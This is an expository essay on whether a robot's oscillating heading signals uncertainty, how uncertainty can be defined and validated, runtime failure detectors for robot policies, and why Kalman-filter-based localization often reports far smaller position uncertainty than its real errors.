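Delay alone can make a robot's heading oscillate. For example, a robot might have a perfect compass but steer by the reading from one cycle earlier. If it starts 10° off course and turns by the full error in that reading each cycle, its error runs 10°, 10°, 0°, −10°, −10°, 0°, 10° and so on indefinitely. If it turns by only half the error, the swings die away. An engineer can therefore stop the oscillation by lowering the steering gain (the strength of the correction), without giving the robot any new information.

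A robot's heading can oscillate even without noisy sensor readings. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) tested a physical robot, CARMEL, with a method in which imaginary forces push the robot away from obstacles and pull it toward the target. The robot steers along the sum of these forces. They switched off its ultrasonic sensors and entered the obstacles in its map by hand, so there were no noisy readings. CARMEL still began to swing when it passed a break in a wall. In a narrow corridor where one wall jutted out, it swung more and more and eventually collided. In a wider corridor, it adjusted smoothly to a similar change.

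Koren and Borenstein derived the condition for stable motion in a corridor:

Lⁿ⁺¹ > 2nWⁿV(T + τ)f

Here V is the robot's speed, W its width, T the time between steering updates, τ the lag of the steering motor and f the ratio of the pushing force to the pulling force. The exponent n sets how steeply the push weakens with distance. If L is the distance from the robot's path to each wall, CARMEL's settings (n = 2, W = 0.8 m, V = 0.8 m/s, T = 0.065 s, τ = 0.3 s, f = 0.8) require at least 0.84 m on each side. At half the speed, 0.67 m would be enough.

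No term in the formula measures what the robot knows. The steering gain, which mattered for the robot with the slow compass, cancels out of the derivation. Confidence affects only the strength of an obstacle's push, which grows as the map becomes more certain that the obstacle exists. Other things being equal, a robot that is surer of the walls is therefore more likely to oscillate between them, contrary to the intuition that oscillation shows uncertainty. Koren and Borenstein eventually replaced the method with one that gave smooth motion on the same hardware at the same sampling rate.

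A supervisor who stopped CARMEL in the narrow corridor would have been right to do so. Oscillation can be a good reason to intervene even when it is weak evidence of uncertainty. But the right remedy depends on the cause. CARMEL needed to slow down or steer differently, and a better map would not have helped.

Two robots can also make each other oscillate. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, compares this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. *NH-TTC (2019)* reproduces it in simulation. Each robot swerves far enough to avoid the collision by itself, then turns back towards its goal once the way is clear, which puts them back on a collision course. The usual remedy is for each robot to make only part of the correction, in this case by using a command halfway between its previous one and the new one. At every step, each robot calculates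 one best command and carries it out, without representing any uncertainty about the other robot. One could argue that it ought to be uncertain, since it keeps mispredicting what the other will do.

Finally, a robot may turn from side to side deliberately, to see more. A security robot that sweeps its camera across a hall every minute will set off most detectors that count heading reversals, whether or not it is uncertain about what is there. A robot may also scan in response to uncertainty, because it lacks information, but the heading trace looks the same in both cases.

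### Uncertainty without oscillation

The robot with the 100-second and 101-second routes stops oscillating if its planner changes course only for a clear improvement, such as a new route that looks at least 5% faster than the current one. With that threshold, the robot would switch less than once in 100,000 plans once it is on the faster route. But its estimates are exactly as noisy as before, and it is just as likely to be wrong at any given moment about which route is faster.

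Such rules are common. Howard recommends them to stop flip-flop, along with a short period in which the robot must follow the route it has chosen. The ROS planner mentioned above has one setting for how much better a new route must be and another for how many seconds must pass before the robot may switch, both defined in *teb_config.h* (Rösmann, 2016). If a supervisor sees one robot reverse more often than another, the difference may therefore come from their settings.

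Smoothed steering hides indecision in another way. If a planner alternates between passing a pillar on the left and on the right, and the controller averages the commands, the heading may hardly move, and it may point at the pillar.

A robot can also stop altogether, which Howard calls paralysis. The planner keeps comparing two near-equal options, and because it assigns a small penalty to setting off, "do nothing" scores slightly better every time. He detects this by counting planning cycles in which the robot doesn't move, while a reversal counter would record zero.

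Movements designed to express a robot's uncertainty don't necessarily oscillate at every level of uncertainty. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) defines five states for a robot arm, in order of increasing uncertainty: confidence, curiosity, hesitance, fear and inactivity. The curious arm swings its gaze by 20° from side to side. The hesitant arm, which is more uncertain by this definition, advances, freezes and backs away, with five pauses and three retreats of 5 cm, but keeps pointing at its target. The inactive arm, the most uncertain, does nothing. Counting left-right reversals would therefore put these states in the wrong order.

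Viewers of the animated arm picked the intended state more often than chance for each of the four moving versions. This is evidence that people can read movements designed to communicate a state, but an ordinary delivery robot's swerves are not designed to do that. *Dance2Hesitate (2026)* mentions that people also hesitate for social reasons, such as negotiating right of way or softening a commitment, so a robot that copies human hesitation may be offering someone else the right of way.

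The robot in the mistaken corridor drives straight too, so its heading gives the supervisor no warning.

### What an oscillating window is worth

None of these cases rules out oscillation as a clue, because a clue may have exceptions. What matters is how many. Suppose an engineer cuts the delivery robot's recordings into short windows and finds out, by some independent means, in which of them the robot was uncertain in the sense the supervisor cares about. Say this is 10% of the windows. The heading oscillates in 60% of those and in 15% of the rest. These figures are invented, and fairly kind to the sign. In 1,000 windows they give:

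| | Oscillating | Not oscillating | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not uncertain | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

The robot was uncertain in only 60 of the 195 windows in which its heading oscillated (31%). A supervisor who takes every oscillation as a sign of uncertainty would therefore be wrong 69% of the time, and would still miss 40% of the windows in which the robot was uncertain.

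An oscillating heading is some evidence that a robot is uncertain. Oscillation is four times as common in uncertain windows as in others, and its AUROC is 0.725. But only 10% of windows are uncertain, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. A steady heading lowers the chance of uncertainty from 10% to 5%.

An oscillating heading is more likely to mean that the robot is uncertain in places where uncertainty is common. If the robot were uncertain in 40% of windows at a confusing junction, and the rates of 60% and 15% still held, it would be uncertain in 73% of the oscillating windows there. That figure would not apply to an open pavement, where the robot is uncertain less often.

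Raising the gap size can reduce false alarms by counting only large swings. Suppose it cuts the two rates to 30% and 3%. The robot is then uncertain in 53% of oscillating windows, but the supervisor misses 70% of the uncertain windows. Which setting is better depends on how harmful needless stops and missed warnings are.

### GroundControl

With real data, an engineer could combine oscillation with other signs. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that follow written instructions to navigate simulated rooms. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, chooses each action from a list of eight, such as moving forward or rotating left. An attempt succeeds if the agent gets within 1 m of its target.

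Darabi and colleagues argue that an agent can be confident at every step and still oscillate, so they look for uncertainty in the whole path. Their score adds five signals, each scaled from 0 to 1.

| Signal | Weight | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular distance to the goal | 0.30 | A distance far from what a Kalman filter predicted, a wide spread in the filter's estimate, or an action the model chose with about 50% confidence |
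| Lack of progress | 0.25 | Ending the attempt far from the goal, relative to the start |
| Unsteady approach | 0.20 | Steps that bring the agent no closer |
| Inefficiency | 0.15 | Much change in distance for little net gain |
| Action reversals | 0.10 | Consecutive actions that undo each other |

Darabi and colleagues tested the score on 300 attempts, 60 in each of five sets of tasks. They sorted the attempts from least to most uncertain, calculated the failure rate for growing shares of the list, starting with the least uncertain attempts, and averaged those rates. They then subtracted the average for a perfect ordering, which puts every success before every failure, so the best possible result is zero. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the navigator, the result was 0.0024, compared with 0.28 for a random ordering and 0.19 for one based on how evenly the agent used its actions. Results with two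 other models were about as good.

That is close to perfect, largely because of how the score works. The progress signal uses the agent's final distance from the goal, which also decides whether the attempt succeeded. If an agent starts 5 m away and stops at 0.8 m, it succeeds, and the progress signal adds 0.04 to its uncertainty. If it stops at 3 m, it fails, and the signal adds 0.15. If every attempt started from the same distance, this signal alone would give every success a lower uncertainty than every failure, whatever the agents did on the way. The inefficiency signal also uses the final distance.

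The score is therefore available only after the attempt ends, when a supervisor can see the result anyway. Darabi and colleagues sketch a version that would run during the attempt and either switch the agent to a recovery routine or halt it, but they don't test recovery. This version uses only the step-by-step components of the first signal, so it leaves out action reversals. It also needs the agent's true distance from the goal. A simulator can supply this, but a robot that has mistaken one corridor for another would calculate it from the wrong position.

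The result is even weaker evidence about oscillation. Reversals can add at most 0.10 to the score, while an agent that moves steadily away from its goal gets 0.45 from the progress and approach signals without reversing. The paper gives no separate result for reversals and doesn't report how the ranking changes without them, so the ranking might be just as good if reversals had a weight of zero.

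The poor results of the rival measure based on action use don't support the claim either. That measure uses the same evenness formula as execution certainty, so an agent that only alternates between left and right turns scores lower (0.33) than one that uses four actions equally on a sensible route (0.67).

Darabi and colleagues define uncertainty as a departure from steady progress towards the goal. Under this definition, an agent that swings back and forth without getting closer is uncertain, whatever the model's own confidence in its actions. The definition does not establish whether reversals warn of failure. Researchers could use the same 300 recordings to help answer that, by counting only the reversals in the first ten steps of each attempt and measuring how well that count alone predicts which attempts fail.

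## What must a definition of uncertainty do to hold up across robots and tasks?

A definition of uncertainty can hold up across robots and tasks if it refers to a claim that may turn out true or false and to the robot's evidence about that claim. A definition that depends on how a particular robot moves can't hold up in this way. Darabi and colleagues, for example, count an agent as uncertain when it departs from steady progress towards its goal. Under this definition, two robots with the same map, sensors and destination could differ in uncertainty only because one steers more sharply.

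Much of the confusion comes from using the word "uncertainty" for three things. A definition states what uncertainty is. An indicator tends to accompany uncertainty, as an oscillating heading sometimes does. A calibrated prediction is a number that agrees with outcomes. The robot that reports 66% before every delivery makes calibrated predictions, but its reports don't depend on what it has seen.

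One definition that could apply to any robot bases uncertainty on how often a claim would be true across all the occasions on which the robot would have the evidence it has now. If the claim "I will reach the door within ten minutes" turns out true on 70% of those occasions, the evidence supports a probability of 70%. The robot is most uncertain about the claim when this probability is 50%, and not uncertain at all when it is 0% or 100%.

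By this definition, the robot that mistook one of two identical corridors for the other is uncertain which one it is in, provided that robots with the same evidence are sometimes in one and sometimes in the other. Its filter's reported standard deviation of 5 cm is therefore overconfident. One could instead define uncertainty by the probability the robot calculates, and call this robot certain but wrong. That is closer to everyday speech, but it doesn't cover a policy that calculates no probabilities. However, to apply the evidence-based definition, an engineer must decide which differences in evidence to ignore, because a robot never has exactly the same evidence twice. Two engineers may decide differently.

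### Hunger and the running wheel

Psychologists often have to measure things that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a quantity a construct. One of their examples is hunger. A researcher can record the time since an animal last ate, but this is only an indicator of hunger, because an animal that has been running since its last meal needs more food than one that has been asleep.

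To test an indicator, a researcher works out how it should behave if it reflects the construct, then checks whether it behaves that way. Cronbach and Meehl describe this process for temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and the mercury thermometer's readings roughly matched their judgments. Different observers also got the same reading from it, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained why mercury expands. By then the thermometer was the better standard, and people trusted it over touch when the two disagreed. A robot's oscillating heading might be useful as touch was, as a rough sign to start an investigation from.

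Too much agreement can also be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl would suspect an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because some younger children should outscore older ones. Similarly, if a robot's evidence supports a 50% chance of success on every run, no measure based on that evidence can separate the successes from the failures. A measure that does separate them has probably used information from after the run.

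Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, add that an indicator must not only agree with other indicators of the same construct but also differ from indicators of other constructs. They reanalyse a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with a running wheel and with a box containing an obstruction the animal had to cross. On the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with a repeat of the same measurement. Hunger scores from the wheel and the box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel scores apparently depended more on the wheel than on whether the animal was hungry or thirsty.

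Heading reversals could fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer measures 30 robots' uncertainty about their position and about their route in two ways, by counting reversals and by measuring how much several trained models disagree. If the two reversal counts correlate at 0.87 across the robots, but reversals and model disagreement about the route correlate at 0.48, the counts probably reflect how the robots steer more than either kind of uncertainty.

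### Five requirements

A definition of uncertainty should:

- name the claim in doubt and the time span it covers
- give a different answer when the relevant evidence changes
- give the same answer when only irrelevant things change
- allow people to score reports against outcomes
- survive being optimized, so that training a robot to look certain doesn't make it count as certain.

A delivery robot may have a 60% chance of arriving within ten minutes and a 97% chance of arriving within an hour. If it reports only that it is "80% certain", nobody can tell what it is certain of. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, use the term "construct drift" for calculating uncertainty about one thing and then using it to support a conclusion about another. An example would be calculating the entropy of a robot's next turn and using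 it to warn the supervisor that the delivery may fail. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the related point that tests of calibration and coverage are meaningful only once it is clear what the uncertainty is about.

New evidence can increase uncertainty. A robot that is 95% sure of its route should become less sure when it meets a locked gate. Cronbach and Meehl recommend experimentally changing the construct an indicator is meant to measure, to see whether the indicator changes with it. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a similar test of people and trained artificial agents, who had to choose between two targets while moving. When the choice was harder, both moved along more curved paths, and both sometimes changed course to correct an initial error. The way an agent moves can therefore be a sign of weak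 evidence, at least when the experimenter controls the evidence.

Whether something is irrelevant depends on the claim. Steering gain is irrelevant to which corridor a robot is in, but it may affect whether the robot arrives, because a robot that swings too widely can hit a wall. A change of units is irrelevant to any claim, so the entropy of a robot's speed, which depends on the units, fails this requirement.

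We can check with a clock whether a robot arrived within ten minutes, then use a proper scoring rule to reward honest probabilities. Psychologists rarely have such a direct check, because no single event settles whether a person is anxious. But the robot that always reports 66% shows that agreement with outcomes is not enough by itself.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss optimization using the example of coaching. A test may be a good measure of ability if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their school work, but it is a poor one if only the scores rise. An engineer can similarly train a robot not to oscillate. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalized a policy during training for changing its actions from one moment to the next, and increased the penalty as training went on. This reduced an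 oscillation score by an average of 63.2% across five simulated control tasks.

In another simulated task, a robot arm had to place a cube on a table. The smoothness penalty cut its oscillation score from 1.700 to 0.221, while its success rate barely changed, from 99.3% to 99.1%. Ahn and colleagues did not measure the arm's uncertainty, but if oscillation defined uncertainty, the arm would have become 87% less uncertain without becoming any more likely to succeed.

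Training a robot to score well against outcomes can also go wrong, because the robot can influence the outcomes. A robot that drives into a ditch every time and reports a 0% chance of arriving gets a perfect Brier score. Engineers can use the score to train the robot's reports, but they need a different goal for its driving.

### Why one confidence score is not enough

A robot is usually unsure about several things at once. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation on robots that combine learned models with explicit planning, Quartey (2026) argues that a single confidence score can hide the differences between them. In one of the dissertation's examples, a robot is told to bring the red book on the table to the sofa. The robot may be unsure which book the person means, whether its grasp will work, or whether its map of the room is still accurate. A confidence score of 54% could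 reflect any of these doubts.

The differences matter because each problem has its own remedy. Quartey suggests that the robot ask the person to clarify an ambiguous instruction, look again if it is unsure what its action did, and try another skill if its plan is infeasible. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) says that whether to look or ask should also depend on how much effort another look takes, whether it is likely to settle the question, and whether the robot could undo a mistake.

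Multiplying separate confidences for the book, the grasp and the map gives the chance that all three are right only if their errors are independent. Quartey points out that one misidentified object can cause errors in the robot's interpretation of the task, its grasp and its update of the map at once. If each confidence is 90%, the product is 73%. The actual chance that all three are right is 90% if they always go wrong together, and 70% if they never go wrong on the same run.

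Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the components are right. Suppose three components each choose between two books and are right 90% of the time, and all three choose the same book. The odds that they are right are 729 to 1 if their errors are independent, but only 9 to 1 if two of them copy the third.

Multiplication works if the probabilities are conditional: the chance that the robot has the right book, times the chance that the grasp works given the right book, times the chance that the map is correct given both. An engineer can estimate these only from runs that record all three together. Quartey also warns that a model's score for a condition such as "the door is open" is not necessarily a calibrated probability. The dissertation presents this as a problem for future research and doesn't test a solution.

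### A two-by-two experiment

An engineer can find out whether an indicator follows a robot's evidence or its steering by changing the two separately. Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction where a sign points to Room 14. In half of the runs the sign is easy to read, and in the other half tape covers most of the arrow. The engineer sets the steering gain low for half of each group and high for the rest, in random order, with 50 runs for each combination. The robot chooses a corridor and reports the chance that it has chosen wrongly. These results are invented:

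| Sign | Steering gain | Heading reversals in 10 seconds | Reported chance of wrong corridor | Wrong corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Low | 1 | 4% | 2 of 50 |
| Covered | Low | 2 | 31% | 15 of 50 |
| Clear | High | 6 | 5% | 3 of 50 |
| Covered | High | 7 | 30% | 16 of 50 |

Covering the sign adds one reversal on average, while raising the gain adds five. Covering the sign also increases the reported chance by 26 percentage points, while raising the gain doesn't change it. The reported chance is therefore a good indicator of the robot's uncertainty about the corridor, and the reversal count is a bad one.

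The difference would matter to a supervisor. If every run is close to the average for its row, an alarm set at four reversals would go off in all 100 high-gain runs. The robot chose wrongly in 19 of those runs and in 17 of the other 100. An alarm set at a reported 20% chance of error would go off in the 100 runs with a covered sign. The robot chose wrongly in 31 of those runs and in 5 of the other 100.

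The averages would be misleading if the two changes interacted. For example, covering the sign might add no reversals at low gain but seven at high gain. Reversals would then be informative only on the high-gain robot, even though the average effect was 3.5 reversals.

The engineer also has to make sure that changing the gain doesn't change the evidence. A robot that swings more may blur its camera images or see the sign from more angles. Stopping every robot at the same spot to read the sign would prevent this. Fifty runs per combination are also too few to show that gain has no effect on errors. The wrong-corridor rate is 2 percentage points higher at high gain, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points lower to 12 points higher.

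Ahn and colleagues ran simulations with a similar layout. They trained a one-legged hopping robot with and without their smoothness penalty, then tested both versions with accurate and with noisy sensor readings. With one of their two learning algorithms, the oscillation scores were:

| Training | Accurate readings | Noisiest readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.51 | 2.50 |
| With smoothness penalty | 0.26 | 1.43 |

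The noise raised the score by about 1.1 on average, and the penalty lowered it by about 1.2, so the smooth robot with noisy readings oscillated about as much as the ordinary robot with accurate ones. Yet the noise cut the smooth robot's total reward by 39%, and an alarm tuned on the ordinary robot would probably miss that loss. Within each version of the robot, though, noisier readings clearly went with more oscillation.

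### When a crude indicator is enough

Someone supervising one robot doing one job may not need a definition that works for all robots. Cronbach and Meehl accept this kind of argument for some tests. An employer who hires people based on how well they manipulate blocks needn't care what the test measures, as long as the scores predict how well they will work.

Some movement measures do predict failure well. Many robots plan a short sequence of actions and make a new plan before they finish it. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) compare the overlapping parts of successive plans. They divide the mismatch by the robot's speed, because a given mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. They also smooth the result over time, because even successful robots sometimes change their plans. The method needs no extra plans from the model, so it adds very little computation.

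With the VLA π0.5 controlling a real robot, this measure scored 0.99 out of 1 for detecting failures on a kitchen task, but only 0.62 on a drawer task and 0.60 on a cup task. With a different VLA, it scored 0.97 on the cup task. Part of the variation may come from how often each robot failed, since the score (the area under a precision-recall curve) tends to be higher when failures are common. Even so, a good result with one model and task is weak evidence that the measure will work with another.

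Seligmann and colleagues add a second detector, for unfamiliar inputs, and raise an alarm if either detector triggers. The second detector tends to do better on tasks where the robot keeps retrying the same action. Even together, the two can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* also combines a check for unfamiliar inputs with a measure of the robot's actions, but its method raises an alarm only if both trigger, because robots can often cope with unfamiliar scenes. Requiring both reduces false alarms but catches fewer failures than accepting either.

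In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures transfer. They trained a small network to predict failure from the size of the robot's commands, the mismatch between successive plans, the elapsed time and a description of the task. From the first quarter of each simulated run, it predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.76. When they applied a network trained on one policy to another policy, the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the type of task. On a real humanoid robot, the network's predictions were right in 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a toy pear and 5 of 12 attempts to pick up a milk carton. That was better than two rival methods, but about as accurate as random guessing.

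Counting reversals is reasonable for a robot that does one job with fixed software, if a missed failure does little harm and someone has recorded enough runs. Suppose the robot failed in 40 of 100 runs with more than five reversals, and in 20 of 400 runs with five or fewer. The supervisor can read a high count as a 40% chance of failure. This prediction is calibrated for that robot, even though nobody has defined its uncertainty. After an update that smooths the steering, the robot might never make more than five reversals, and the supervisor would give every run a 5% chance of failure. Someone therefore needs to record new runs after each change to the steering, the planner or the job.

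## Do robots' position errors stay within the uncertainty they report?

Robots' position errors are often larger than the uncertainty the robots report, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. A carefully designed filter reports about the right uncertainty in simulations where the noise matches its assumptions. But on recordings from real sensors, four lidar filters reported uncertainties of millimetres when their errors were centimetres to metres.

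### How a Kalman filter calculates its uncertainty

A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of the robot's position and a covariance, which describes the likely error in that estimate. Suppose the delivery robot drives down a straight corridor, so that the covariance is a single variance. It starts at 0 cm with a variance of 4 cm² (a standard deviation of 2 cm). The filter then repeats two steps:

1. **Predict.** The wheels measure 100 cm of travel. The filter moves its estimate to 100 cm and adds 8 cm² for possible wheel slip, which raises the variance to 12 cm².
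2. **Update.** A laser measurement with a variance of 6 cm² puts the robot at 103 cm. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards this reading. The fraction, called the gain, is 12/(12 + 6) = 2/3, so the new estimate is 102 cm. The variance falls to (1 − 2/3) × 12 = 4 cm².

Barrau and Bonnabel (2016), in *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, give the general form for several dimensions:

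- Predict: P becomes FPFᵀ + GQGᵀ
- Gain: K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + R)⁻¹
- Update: P becomes (I − KH)P

P is the covariance, Q is the noise in the robot's motion, and R is the noise in its measurements. F describes how earlier errors affect the position, G describes how new motion noise affects it, and H describes how the measurements depend on it.

The variance doesn't depend on the laser reading. If the laser had put the robot at 200 cm, the estimate would have moved to 167 cm, but the variance would still be 4 cm². A mismatch of 100 cm strongly suggests that something is wrong, because the typical mismatch is about 4 cm according to the filter's noise figures. Engineers often make filters reject such readings, but the reported variance still comes from the noise figures they entered.

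### Errors in units of the reported uncertainty

The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the error and P is the covariance the robot reports. In one dimension, this is the squared error divided by the reported variance. If the robot reports a variance of 4 cm², an error of 2 cm gives a NEES of 4/4 = 1. If it reports 4 mm², which is 0.04 cm², the same error gives a NEES of 100. The robot in the mistaken corridor has a NEES of 57,600.

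In two or more dimensions, the NEES also depends on the direction of the error. If a robot reports a standard deviation of 1 m along a corridor and 10 cm across it, a 50 cm error scores 0.25 along the corridor and 25 across it.

If the errors average zero and the covariance is right, the expected normalized estimation error squared (NEES) equals the number of dimensions. Each dimension contributes 1 on average, because NEES divides the squared error by the variance, and the average squared error equals the variance. The expected value is therefore 2 for a point on a floor plan, 3 if the filter also estimates heading, and 6 for position and orientation in three dimensions. A higher average means the robot is overconfident, and a lower one means it is underconfident. A single value proves little, since in one dimension even accurate reports give a NEES above 3.84 one time in 20.

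Some papers, including Barrau and Bonnabel's, divide the NEES by the number of dimensions, which makes the target 1. Readers therefore need to check which version a paper uses. A published value of 3 for position and heading is ideal if the NEES was not divided, but if it was, the squared errors are three times as large as the filter reported.

The NEES doesn't reward precision. A robot with typical errors of 2 m gets an average of 1 per dimension if it reports 2 m, just like a robot with typical errors of 2 cm that reports 2 cm. The logarithmic score, which is the negative log-likelihood applied to a position, takes precision into account. For bell-shaped errors in d dimensions it is

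score = ½ NEES + ½ ln(det P) + (d/2) ln 2π

and lower is better. The first term penalizes errors that are large compared with the report, and the second penalizes vague reports.

*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) calculates this score for an error of 2 cm. The first two rows of the table are the paper's example, and the third shows a report that is too cautious by the same factor.

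| Reported variance | NEES | ½ NEES | ½ ln(variance) | Score, including the constant 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 cm² | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 mm² | 100 | 50 | −1.6 | 49 |
| 400 cm² | 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Reporting a hundredth of the correct variance worsens the score by 47 points, while reporting 100 times the correct variance worsens it by less than 2. Measuring in metres instead of centimetres would shift all three scores by the same amount. The root mean square error, the usual measure of accuracy, is 2 cm in every row.

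### The robot that stood still

Many robots must build a map while working out where they are on it, a task called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The ordinary Kalman filter is exact only when readings change in proportion to the quantities it estimates. This isn't the case when a robot turns, because the objects around it move along arcs relative to the robot. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) uses an approximation called linearization, which replaces each curve with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate.

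*A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) studies a robot that stands still, is unsure of its heading, and measures the distance and direction of landmarks. It proves that the extended Kalman filter (EKF) always produces an inconsistent map, meaning one whose errors are larger than the covariance allows. Each time the robot measures a new landmark again, the filter reports a smaller heading uncertainty.

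The robot can't really be learning its heading this way. It is like someone in an unfamiliar field who doesn't know which way is north and measures the direction of a tree relative to the way they are facing. Repeating the measurement helps them locate the tree relative to themselves, but it can't help them find north.

Julier and Uhlmann saw the same problem in simulations of a moving vehicle, but it became apparent only after several hundred updates, so a short test could miss it. In *Consistency of the EKF-SLAM Algorithm* (2006), Bailey and colleagues found that the filter becomes very overconfident once the true heading uncertainty passes a limit. Engineers usually can't detect this without ground truth, an independent record of where the robot was, though a badly affected filter may make sudden large corrections.

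The cause is the linearization. Suppose the landmark is about 10 m ahead. Let s be the sideways error in its mapped position and δ the robot's heading error in radians. For a landmark at distance r, a small heading error shifts the expected reading sideways by rδ, so the mismatch between the reading and the map is s − rδ. The filter doesn't know r exactly. If it uses an estimate of 10.0 m for the first reading and 10.2 m for the second, its equations are:

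- first mismatch = s − 10.0δ
- second mismatch = s − 10.2δ

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.2δ, so the filter treats the difference between the readings as a measurement of the robot's heading, even though neither the robot nor the landmark has moved. If both equations used the true distance, the subtraction would give zero.

Each false measurement constrains the heading only weakly. If the sideways noise is 10 cm, two readings alone would give a heading with a standard deviation of about 40°. But 400 readings that alternated between the two distances would reduce this to about 3°, even though the robot had learned nothing about its heading. In practice, the distance estimates settle, so the reported uncertainty shrinks more slowly.

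*Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis, 2008) proved a general version. A robot that measures only relative positions can't find out where its whole map lies (two coordinates) or which way the map is turned. The standard EKF treats only the two coordinates as unknowable, and wrongly gains information about the rotation. Increasing the sensor noise that the filter assumes doesn't solve this. In the example above, it would slow the false learning, but the 0.2δ would remain.

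Their remedy is to linearize using the first estimate of each position, even after better ones become available. The robot in the example would use 10.0 m in both equations, so the heading error would cancel. They compared the filters in 100 simulated runs, in which a robot drove ten loops past 20 landmarks:

| Filter | NEES for position and heading (target 3) | Position error |
| --- | --- | --- |
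| Standard EKF | 12.79 | 0.98 m |
| EKF using first estimates | 3.68 | 0.70 m |
| EKF linearized at the true positions (impossible in practice) | 3.05 | 0.69 m |

The simulated sensors were noisier than most real ones, to make the effect easier to see, so the improvement would probably be smaller on an ordinary robot.

The position error also fell because a filter uses its covariance to weigh new readings. Suppose the robot in the corridor is standing still with an error of 2 cm but reports a variance of 0.04 cm². The gain for the next laser reading is then 0.04/6.04, less than 1%, so the filter hardly corrects the error.

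Barrau and Bonnabel solve the same problem by defining the error in coordinates where a rotation of the whole map always has the same form. The filter can then use its latest estimates without gaining false information about the rotation. In 50 simulated runs, its NEES stayed close to their target of 1. In one run of the standard EKF, the reported heading uncertainty shrank while the actual error moved outside the 99% range.

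These remedies remove one mathematical cause of overconfidence. But in both sets of simulations, the researchers could give the filters the right noise figures because they had chosen the noise themselves, whereas someone using a real sensor has to estimate it.

### Four lidar filters on 67 tracks

Rønning and colleagues tested four filters on recordings from real sensors. All four estimate a vehicle's movement from lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and three also use accelerometers and gyroscopes. Twelve of the 67 tracks came from people carrying the sensors through outdoor places with many distinct shapes. The other 55 came from a dataset chosen to be difficult, with symmetrical or featureless surroundings.

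For each track, the team divided the median NEES by 2.37, the median that accurate reports would give in three dimensions. The result is the factor by which the reported variance was too small. The table gives the median of this factor across tracks.

| Filter | Error, easier tracks | Variance too small by | Error, harder tracks | Variance too small by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-LIO2 | 0.09 m | 5,600 times | 8.0 m | 2.2 million times |
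| Faster-LIO | 0.12 m | 14,000 times | 1.9 m | 280,000 times |
| Point-LIO | 0.23 m | 570 times | 0.77 m | 1,600 times |
| I2EKF-LO | 2.4 m | 6.7 million times | 31 m | 23 million times |

The reported variances were therefore too small by 2 to 7 orders of magnitude. The reported standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances, were 24 to 4,800 times too small. For all four filters, on both sets of tracks, the median coverage of the reported 90% regions was zero, so they almost never contained the true position.

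The filters reported more uncertainty on the harder tracks, centimetres instead of millimetres, but their errors grew far more. In the worst case, a filter in an urban tunnel reported centimetres of uncertainty while its estimate was kilometres off. The average error was at least 5 m on 21 to 43 of the 55 harder tracks, depending on the filter. These failures don't explain the overconfidence, because the median NEES was still between 1,000 and 100,000 on the tracks where the filters had smaller errors.

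Difficult surroundings don't explain the overly small covariances either. A measure of how well the shapes in each scan could fix the position accounted for at most 1.4% of the variation in the logarithm of the NEES. The linearization error that affected the stationary robot doesn't explain them, because that error takes hundreds of updates to build up, and these covariances were far too small after one update.

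The exact factors are uncertain for several reasons. The reference positions have errors, which neither dataset reports in full. Before scoring, the team also shifted and rotated each estimated track to best fit the reference, which makes the filters' errors look smaller. Neighbouring errors are also so similar that a long track contains little independent evidence. In an example from the paper, the correlation between one scan and the next is 0.99, which makes 1,000 scans equivalent to fewer than six independent ones. But these problems are far too small to explain a factor of 570, let alone several million.

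The result is less certain for other kinds of estimator, because all four filters are variants of the EKF. The team also tested GLIM, which re-estimates a window of recent scans together rather than finalizing each one in turn. On the easier tracks, GLIM was much less overconfident than the four filters, but its variances were still about 30 times too small, and its 90% regions contained the true position only about 4% of the time.

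### How 5,700 points become 0.7 mm

On one of the easier tracks, Fast-LIO2 matched about 5,700 laser points per scan to surfaces in its map. Its settings gave each point a noise variance of 0.001 m², a standard deviation of about 3.2 cm. A point on a wall measures only the distance to that wall, so it constrains the robot's position in only one direction. If the points are spread evenly over three directions, about 1,900 constrain the position in each.

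Averaging n independent measurements divides the standard deviation by √n. This gives

3.2 cm / √1,900 ≈ 0.07 cm

or 0.7 mm from a single scan. The actual error on this track was about 6 cm, more than 80 times as large.

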